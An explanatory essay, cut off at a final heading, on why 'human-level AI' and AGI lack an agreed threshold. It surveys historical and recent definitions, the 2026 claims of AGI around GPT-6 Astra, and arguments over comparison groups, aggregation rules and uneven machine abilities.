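# Why "human-level AI" is an ill-defined threshold, and whether general learning machines would be superhuman from the start

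## What people have meant by human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at some set of tasks. Researchers have used the idea since the 1950s to measure the field's progress, and many forecasts of AI's effects depend on when machines reach it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a related term for AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually judged against human ability. Neither term has an agreed definition. People differ over whom the machine has to match, at which tasks and at what cost, so two careful observers can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. "Superhuman" is a little clearer. A superhuman system beats the best humans at a stated task, and a generally superhuman one does so at nearly all tasks.

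In September 2026 two executives said that AGI had arrived, or probably had. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He had made the same claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested a test for AGI, whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang's September post didn't mention that test, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

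Brockman told the launch briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI. He now thought that most people would put the threshold somewhere around the previous model, Astra itself, or the next one.

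The AGI Society, which represents researchers who work on general intelligence, replied on September 10 in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, but conceded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The society compared Astra's results with a long list of tests proposed since 1950 and found that nobody had yet tried the model on some of the abilities those tests measure.

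### From the imitation game to AGI

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game instead of defining intelligence. A judge reads a typed conversation between a person and a machine, and the machine counts as intelligent if the judge cannot reliably pick it out. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, describes how Eliza, a mid-1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements back into questions, persuaded some users that it understood them. Kahn also notes that in 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition while lacking most human cognitive skills. By then, critics had complained for years that the game depended too much on language and was too detached from the physical world. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, found it odd that these critics demanded tests even broader and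 harder than Turing's.

Other pioneers predicted what machines would achieve without proposing a test for it. Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) printed an address that Herbert Simon had read to American operations researchers the previous November. They expected that in the "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive" with the range to which people had applied their minds (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*). The chess forecast came true in 1997, about three decades late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The broader forecast is harder to check, because Simon and Newell gave no way of listing the problems or of deciding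 when a machine had "handled" one.

Simon used a different yardstick in 1960, when he wrote in a book on management that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years (quoted in Henshall's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, 2024). In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another of the field's founders, turned the same idea into the employment test, which measures progress by the share of people's paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on one of his lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranked this test as more demanding than two others, one in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house and one in which it must enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

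Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology to describe systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", but few people noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in the early 2000s while helping the computer scientist Ben Goertzel name a book. They emphasized "general" to set their ambition apart from the machine learning of the day, in which each program learned one narrow task.

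Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cites that breadth to argue that AGI arrived years ago, while many people now use "AGI" to mean something far above any human. Goertzel thinks "the human level is an arbitrary point" on the way to greater ability.

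Companies then began to define AGI in economic terms. DeepMind put AGI on the front page of its first business plan in 2010. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to reporting that Kahn cites, a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as technology able to generate $100 billion in profits. A very good narrow product could earn that much, while a brilliant general one might not if rivals copied it. By 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

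### Four choices behind any claim

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to the September claims in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* by asking which humans were meant, what the machines were smarter at, and under what conditions and with what tools or memory. Her questions point to three choices, and a fourth is how to combine many results into one. Anyone who says that a machine is at human level has made all four, knowingly or not. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to translate a forty-clause contract from Portuguese into English.

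Whether a machine counts as human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. Most adults cannot translate the contract, so any passable machine would beat the average adult. It is less certain to beat a bilingual law student, and it may lose to a certified legal translator with twenty years' practice. The human range for a task is the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance, and the human baseline is the particular human score that a tester compares with the machine's. Three statistics help to place a performance within the range.

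- A percentile is the share of a comparison group that a performance beats. On the American bar exam GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which put it in the top tenth of test-takers, while its predecessor's 213 fell in the bottom tenth, as Henshall reports. The group matters: the same 298 would rank differently among practising lawyers or among the general public.
- A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread around an average. Where scores form a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the middle. On IQ tests the unit is 15 points, so that band runs from 85 to 115.
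- An Elo rating comes from chess, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, counting draws as half. To rate translators this way, a tester could show readers two unlabelled versions of a clause and record which they prefer. The ratings would put the translators in order without settling whether any of them is good enough for a contract.

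Whether an AI counts as human-level depends on which tasks are included and how they are defined. "Translate the contract" could mean only producing English text, or it could include the rest of a professional's work, such as calling the client about an ambiguous clause, knowing that a Brazilian legal term has no English equivalent, and taking responsibility for mistakes. Using an exam designed for people doesn't settle which tasks to include. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that such exams are meant to distinguish between people, and that their designers take for granted the abilities all people share. A translators' exam has no question on whether the candidate would notice a missing page, because examiners assume that any human would, but a machine might not.

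**The aggregation rule.** An aggregation rule turns many scores into one verdict. Suppose a certified translator scores 100 on each part of the job, and a machine scores 150 for terminology, 130 for grammar, 120 for consistency, 90 for layout and 40 for spotting ambiguous clauses. These scores, listed ability by ability, are the machine's capability profile. The machine is above human level if the rule uses the average, which is 106, or if it requires the machine to beat the translator on most parts, since it does so on three of the five. It falls short if the rule requires four fifths of the parts. That is roughly the standard the AI commentators Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set when they proposed ten tasks and counted eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The machine also falls short if the lowest score decides, because 40 is far below the translator's 100.

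Much of the dispute over Astra was about this rule, though few people said so. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is very likely right, but such a failure counts against a claim of human-level AI only under a rule that disqualifies a system for a single weakness.

Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on how much time and money each side may spend. A human translator might take three days and charge several hundred dollars. The machine might take a minute and cost a few cents, or it might write five hundred drafts and compare them at a cost above the translator's fee. If both are limited to one minute, the human loses. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on AI forecasting, asked whether a machine that reproduces one person's behavior for ten billion dollars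 a year is at human level. It distinguished human level at any cost, which matters for what such a machine might do and how people would react to it, from human level at human cost, which matters for jobs and economic growth.

The budget also includes tools and memory. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers inside the neural network. While it works, it can also directly consult the text in its context window. Its knowledge of Portuguese is in the weights, while the contract, the client's glossary and last year's agreement go into the context window. If the tester lets the translator look things up but withholds the glossary from the machine, the two are no longer working under the same conditions. Such details can decide a result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, solved 62.7% of a puzzle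 test with one kind of supporting software and 98.6% with another.

It is harder to settle whether to count the training a system needs. A human translator learns the trade from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model. How much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience is called sample efficiency. Joscha Bach, another of the researchers who took up AGI early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. A company hired to translate has no reason to care about sample efficiency, since someone else has already paid to train the model.

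The yardsticks that people have actually used fill in some of these choices and leave others open.

| Yardstick | Which humans | Which tasks | Aggregation rule | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | A conversation partner and a judge | Typed conversation | The judge cannot reliably tell | No limit on the machine's cost |
| Nilsson's employment test | People in ordinary jobs | Paid work | Share of jobs done acceptably | Open |
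| OpenAI's charter | Open | Economically valuable work | Most of it | Open |
| AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers | Human workers | Every task | All of them | Cheaper than people, and without help |
| Huang's answer in March 2026 | Open | Building a $1 billion company | One success | Open |

The survey definition has the most complete row in the table, but "human workers" could mean typical workers or the best in each trade. Recent definitions are more specific about which people to compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, specifies a "well-educated adult".

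### Two questions and three views

People arguing about human-level AI often conflate whether the threshold is well defined with whether a machine could stay near it for long. Machines could cross even a precise threshold quickly. If the threshold were the median score of certified translators on a particular exam, for the same fee and in the same three days, a system could be below it in March and far above it by summer. A system could also spend thirty years in a range where experts disagree about whether it is human-level. So showing that the threshold is vague does not show that machines will pass it quickly. Goertzel's remark that the human level is arbitrary does not make it undefined, just as sea level is an arbitrary but usable baseline for measuring mountains.

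How long a machine stays within the human range depends on how wide that range is and how fast the machine improves. If translators' abilities spanned 800 Elo points, a system that gained 40 points a year would take twenty years to go from the level of the weakest to that of the best, and one that gained 400 a year would take two. The width depends on which humans one counts. If the range starts at professional translators, it is narrower, and the same machine crosses it in less time.

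One view is that testers can check whether a machine has reached human level once they specify the people, the tasks, the rule for comparison and the budget. This view is compatible with any estimate of how long machines will stay at that level. Another view is that there is no single human level to reach, because machines' mix of strengths and weaknesses is so unlike people's that each set of choices gives its own threshold and its own date, and none has a better claim to be called "human level" than the rest.

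The remaining view is that a general learning machine would be superhuman as soon as it was general, because it could be copied and would apply a computer's speed and memory to every task it learned. AI Impacts gave a version of this argument based only on the unevenness of machIne abilities. If a machine must be at least as good as a human at every mental skill to count as human-level, then by the time it masters the last one it will be far better at many of the others. People can accept this view whether or not they think the threshold can be defined precisely. Those who think it can may expect machines to pass it without stopping, while those who think there is no single human level already start from the same uneven abilities.

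## The view that the threshold can be fixed by choosing a comparison

Many useful words are vague until somebody draws a line. Most countries set the start of adulthood at eighteen, for example, and banks and election officials can easily apply that rule. People who find "human-level AI" a workable idea think researchers can treat it the same way. If someone specifies the people, the tasks, the aggregation rule and the budget, others can test the resulting threshold, and critics can propose a different one. The line will be somewhat arbitrary, as eighteen is, but some lines suit a given purpose better than others, which is why countries set separate ages for driving and for drawing a pension.

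### Four definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes rating a system's generality as narrow or general, and its performance at one of five levels, instead of setting a single threshold. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. "Skilled" here means having the relevant skill, so testers would compare a machine's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains the comparison with skilled adults by pointing out that employers fill most jobs with people who specialize in them, so beating a randomly selected person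 isn't very interesting.

The tasks are cognitive, not physical, and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. To qualify as Competent AGI, a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. "Levels of AGI" considers this level the closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. As of September 2023, it placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at Emerging, because they were Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks.

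The ladder is appealing partly because it accommodates rival definitions of AGI. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AGI had arrived, comparing the language models of the day to the ENIAC of 1945, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Morris and colleagues place that claim at Emerging and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Two people who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may agree about what a machine can do but have different levels in mind.

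The weak part is the rule for combining results across tasks. The paper requires a system to match the median skilled person on "most" tasks, but it also gives the expected eventual pass mark as a very high percentage, though probably not 100. Under a third rule, a system is not an AGI if there are tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system could pass the first rule while failing the other two. The paper doesn't list the tasks, decide whether any should be compulsory, or limit running costs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as summarized in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also object to the two-way split between narrow and general and propose five levels of generality.

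*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, is much more specific about tasks. Its standard is a well-educated adult, whose abilities it divides up using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. It then scores two OpenAI models, with each ability worth 10% of the total and 100% meaning AGI.

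| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

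These scores are now history. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra, but the project's website still lists only the two older models.

Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero on long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also explain that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not merely someone with a degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes the standard to require parity across the entire profile, which the systems scored in 2025 clearly lacked. It also points out that the definition doesn't settle whether performing when prompted is enough.

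Even with the people and tasks settled, the result depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks the same scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them, so a single very low score greatly reduces the result. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, and its geometric mean is 6.3. The 6.3 is somewhat suspect, because a geometric mean that includes a true zero is zero. It implies that the zero was replaced with a tiny number, about 0.0001, and replacing it with 1 would give about 40. GPT-5, with half marks for culture, has an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric mean of 87.

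The strictest of the four definitions comes from the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, in which high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore tasks where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt. Physical work counts, so a single manual trade that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. In discussing what it means to reproduce human work, AI Impacts imagined an AI that puts every hairdresser out of business with haircuts that are very cheap but slightly worse in some respects. That AI would fail the survey definition even after replacing every hairdresser, because its haircuts are not better. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*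 objects that this milestone will come after the events people should be watching for.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower bar. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI, but the match is loose, because Morris and colleagues meant the median of *skilled* adults. Its artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every domain. Genewein and colleagues see no need to define either term sharply. They think of intelligence as a continuum, following a theoretical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and care mainly that the two levels are far apart. This is a fair defence of vagueness, because two levels that are far apart can be ranked even if each is located only roughly.

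### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system scores at the 99th, 95th, 80th, 60th and 30th percentiles of adults on five abilities. Whether it is at human level depends on the rule testers apply. The last column of the table gives the share of people who would meet the same standard if the five abilities were unrelated.

| Rule | The system's result | Share of people who would pass |
|---|---|---|
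| Median or better on most abilities | Passes, on four of five | 50% |
| Median or better on every ability | Fails, because of the 30th percentile | 3% |
| 90th percentile or better on most abilities | Fails, with only two of five | About 1% |
| Average percentile above 50 | Passes, with an average of 73 | 50% |

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share who reach the median on every ability would be higher than 3%. If abilities follow bell curves and every pair has a moderately strong correlation of 0.5, the share is one in six. "Median on every ability" is still an odd meaning for "human level", since most humans would fail it. "Median on most" is much closer to what people mean by a typical person, since half of all people pass.

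The system's average percentile is 73, but it probably beats more than 73% of people overall. Most people are strong in some things and weak in others, so their averages bunch more tightly around the middle than their separate scores do. In standard deviations, the system's five results are 2.33, 1.64, 0.84, 0.25 and −0.52, with an average of 0.91. With the same correlation of 0.5, about 88% of people would have a lower average.

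Changing the comparison group can reverse the verdict on the same machine. Suppose that only a quarter of adults have any training in each ability, and that all of them outperform every untrained adult. The 99th percentile of all adults is then only the 96th percentile of trained adults, the 95th becomes the 80th, and the 80th becomes the 20th. The system's two remaining scores are lower than every trained adult's. It now reaches the median on only two of the five abilities, and fails a test it passed comfortably when compared with all adults. If Genewein and colleagues mean "the median human" literally, they would have to call the system an AGI, while Morris and colleagues would not even call it Competent.

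A defender of this view can accept all these results, because they follow from the same five measurements and anyone can check them. Problems arise when someone reports a verdict without stating the rule used to reach it.

### The argument that AI already qualifies

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued that machines had already crossed any reasonable line. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, started from a common working definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then considered what people demand of one another. Nobody has to be free of error, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, and nobody has to master everything. General intelligence also comes in degrees among people, and few would deny it to a neighbour who will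 never win a science prize. So a machine need not match the best human, let alone all of them combined. To ask for that, they think, is to confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, gave the conclusion in an article by Erika Johnson for the university: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

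The four accept that there is no bright line and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. People can still recognize that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Between these clear cases, evidence accumulates in tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and decent conversation. Johnson reports that in a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The four thought that current models met both tiers. Above these they put a superhuman tier of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human reaches either.

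Many critics replied that good answers are poor evidence of intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, revived the old example of a gigantic look-up table that could in principle reply sensibly to anything a judge types, though nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin considers that knowledge legitimate evidence, not bias. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the role they play, and Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, denies that minds and language models are directly comparable. These objections concern the word "intelligence" and don't refute a claim about human-level performance. Morris and colleagues had defined AGI by what a system can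 do, regardless of how it works inside, partly to avoid this dispute.

The inner workings do matter to performance if they cause failures that the tests miss, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this happens. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to keep issuing firm verdicts. The ratings alone would not have shown this difference. They conclude that scores on fixed tests are weak evidence of reliability in new situations. In their view, such reliability was the original point of AGI, and Chen's group has quietly redefined the term.

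Newer results weaken part of their case. They discounted AI's early proofs of open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems were obscure. Genewein and colleagues now list a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, break down in finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Neither problem was obscure, and these results make the superhuman tier look much less remote than it did in February.

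Two other commenters on Daily Nous found gaps in the argument. Daniel Story noticed that the essay defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias, even though human brains also control bodies. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. Chen and colleagues had already answered this idea with the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which needed only to answer accurately when asked, but Conner thought their reply far too quick. Both disputes are about which tasks to include. Chen and colleagues would have done better to list the tasks, since their working definition, read strictly, includes more than they want.

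Todd looked at much the same models in early 2026 and concluded that they were not AGI. They knew more languages than any human and could finish programming jobs of several hours at expert level. But they were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also struggled to learn from experience over more than about a week, and were easy to cheat when they ran a vending machine. Todd doesn't seem to disagree much with Chen's group about what the models could do. But Todd compares them with people skilled at each task, while Chen's group asks whether they have more gaps than we would forgive in a single person.

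This supports the view that stating the comparison clears up most of the argument, but it also weakens the case for leniency. Every person has gaps, but most are of a familiar kind, like not knowing calculus or Portuguese. An adult who could never keep any project going into a third day would seem seriously impaired, whatever their olympiad score. Chen and colleagues are right that a general intelligence may have weaknesses, but that doesn't show that it may have these particular weaknesses.

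### When the destination is close

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. From far away the name is clear, although the region has no sharp edge. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know whether San Jose counts, because the road is the same for the first two thousand miles. Near the end, the passengers may start to argue about whether they have arrived.

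The analogy explains why researchers could use the term "AGI" sensibly for decades without agreeing on a definition. In 2005 no machine was near any of the proposed thresholds, and the term was enough to distinguish the goal from narrow software such as spam filters. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) uses a similar image, a fuzzy cloud that is easy to point at from a distance. But today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term now means different things to different listeners. Toner notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

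Irving's picture suggests a remedy, which is to name a more precise target, as a traveller who has reached the outskirts of the Bay Area would name a street in Oakland. Toner similarly recommends naming the milestone that you think will change things, such as fully automated AI research, or systems that no longer need people to supply their energy and chips. Todd's list includes AI that can do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled human would charge. These examples support the view that a threshold can be fixed by choosing a comparison, but they also make the phrase "human-level" unnecessary.

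How much the vagueness matters depends on how much time separates the different definitions of human-level AI. Nobody knows how long machines will take to get from "median on most cognitive tasks" to "every task better and more cheaply". If they take a year, the argument over the exact date of human-level AI is a quibble, but if they take fifteen, a forecast that doesn't specify the threshold is nearly useless to anyone planning a career or a law. Toner expects large gaps because AI's abilities are so uneven. Greg Brockman's range of three successive OpenAI models suggests small ones, at least between the definitions he had in mind.

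AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even a precise threshold would be of little use. If a company announced AGI under some agreed definition, they say, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to act differently, because crossing the line marks no sudden change in what AI systems are like or how they affect the world. That may be true of a general threshold, but it is harder to believe of a specific one. A firm that pays for translation would change its plans as soon as a machine could do the whole job reliably for less.

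### A human mark that moves

All the definitions so far compare machines with people as though people's abilities stayed the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that education, textbooks and better technology make humans more capable, so the human level keeps rising. One of Todd's readers gave the example that an expert can do far more mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and far more again with the program Mathematica. If work done with any tool counts as human performance, no machine could ever be superhuman, because humans could first build a superintelligence and then use it to do any task.

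Genewein and colleagues reply by fixing the conditions of the comparison. They keep the AGI threshold at roughly the median of today's individuals. For superintelligence, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence has to outperform that group reliably, in a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of labour, roughly the effort of a whole research field, while the machine would have at most one year. The 2010 limit prevents the group from building a superintelligence first.

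The paper also considers, but rejects, a definition under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the results. This definition doesn't require a date, but it could set a much higher threshold, since people might go on improving an AI's work long after it had overtaken them. It also makes it easy to forget that humans would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

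Fixing a date stops the mark from moving, which shows that the difficulty isn't insurmountable, but nobody can run the comparison. It would require isolating twenty thousand experts for a decade with the software of 2010, and those experts couldn't unlearn what their fields have discovered since. Testers would have to estimate how the group would have done, and the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes and more of the interesting problems involve things that didn't exist in 2010. For the AGI mark, testers can easily recruit today's median adults, but the mark isn't tied to a date, and Genewein and colleagues don't say whether those adults may use a search engine or another AI.

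Morris and colleagues left the question of tools open and suggested that the answer should depend on the task. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is who would otherwise be driving. The company with the Portuguese contract likewise has to compare the machine with a translator who has this year's software, and make the comparison again next year. A researcher who wants to know how far machines have come since 2010, however, needs a fixed baseline.

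## The view that there is no single level to reach

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, expects "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence. He accepts that a single scale of intelligence has some relevance for humans but considers it "completely inapplicable" to AI, because machines' abilities differ so much from one kind of mental work to another. For example, a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember at all.

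Russell expects general-purpose AI, which he defines as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans perform well. He thinks comparing such systems with people will be meaningless by the time they exist, because their speed, memory and input bandwidth will almost certainly have put them far ahead in many areas. On this view, people could still recognize a machine that did well at everything humans do well, but there would be no earlier point at which AI equaled humans.

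### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think AI will never have a humanlike mix of abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they call the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence" and describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that engineers would have to make today's chatbots worse at some things and better at others to get one that performs like a normal adult. She warns that anyone who expects such a machine to arrive before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

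Chilson and Schwitzgebel dislike "human-level" as a standard partly because people keep moving it. Mastery of chess, for example, seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see no principled reason to single out our species. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they lack human skills such as spelling, but nobody treats ape-level AI as the goal.

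Their most important argument is that no fact determines how to weight and combine a system's scores on different mental tasks. Suppose a researcher weights every type of mental task, scores a system on each and combines the results, perhaps with a heavy penalty for being hopeless at something important. The system might get 3.56 on this "Model X", but somebody else could build a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

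Economists have the same difficulty with the cost of living. If rents rise while televisions get cheaper, prices alone don't determine whether life has become more expensive. Statisticians therefore weight each item by what households spend on it, although a pensioner and a student would need different weights. Someone interested in jobs could likewise weight tasks by the wages employers pay for them, which is close to the idea behind OpenAI's charter. A purpose can therefore make some weights much better than others, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still holds against a level of intelligence meant to be valid for every purpose.

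This view also affects how much a single result can prove. An image classifier can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after researchers alter the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool humans without leading anyone to conclude that humans lack general intelligence. They therefore reject the common criticism that these errors prove the classifier understands nothing. They are just as wary of impressive results. A high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person, because those abilities tend to go together in humans, but not in a language model. The comparison with optical illusions is weaker when a failure keeps recurring in ordinary work, because illusions rarely stop people from doing their jobs.

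Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects to the word "human" because it doesn't specify which people, which tasks, how to aggregate the results, or what budget to allow. He concludes that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. He proposes measuring a system's average performance over a stated mix of tasks, within a stated budget. A system would then be general only relative to that mix.

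Majumdar also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. This is true mainly of systems close to the pass mark. If scores run from 0 to 100, changing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most one point, so a system that averages 95 would still clear a pass mark of 90. In Majumdar's view, claims of AGI that leave out these details are undefined rather than false. People who think the threshold can be fixed by choosing a comparison could agree.

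### Ranking two lists of scores

These arguments can be made more exact by giving each system a capability profile, which is a list of its scores. One system ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. This rule doesn't require weighting the items, but it cannot rank Russell's search engine and chess program against each other, because each is better at something.

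If the rule puts one system first, any set of positive weights will too. Otherwise, the order depends on the weights. The search engine comes first if nearly all the weight is on memory, and the chess program does if nearly all of it is on planning.

How often the rule can rank two systems depends on how many abilities are on the list and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose abilities follow bell curves and we pick two systems at random from the same population. With two unrelated abilities, the chance that one system is better at both is 1 in 2. With ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one is better at all of them is 1 in 512.

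| Abilities on the list | Pairs the rule can rank if abilities are unrelated | If every correlation is 0.5 | If every correlation is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 35% |

The rule can rank many more pairs when abilities are correlated, but even at a correlation of 0.7 it leaves about half the pairs unranked when comparing five abilities and about two thirds when comparing ten.

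The same thing happens with real models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows Astra ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test with a result for both, so Astra ranks higher however those tests are weighted. But Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Sol still did better at presenting its work in long office projects. Once that item is included, the ranking depends on the weights, and adding more items can't change that.

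Even on OpenAI's own list of benchmarks, neither Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the rival company Anthropic, leads on every test. Astra scores 97.6% to Fable's 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while Fable scores 65.0% to Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions.

Under this rule, early electronic computers did not rank below humans on any list that included arithmetic, because they were already better at it than anyone. A machine also won't rank above humans as long as people are better at anything on the list. All of AI's progress so far has taken place between ranking below humans and ranking above them, and the rule doesn't define a midpoint.

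The rule does set one threshold without weights, which a machine reaches when it is at least as good as people at everything on the list. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers use a similar definition. The threshold still depends on what the list includes, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will reach it. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains.

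### A formula for intelligence

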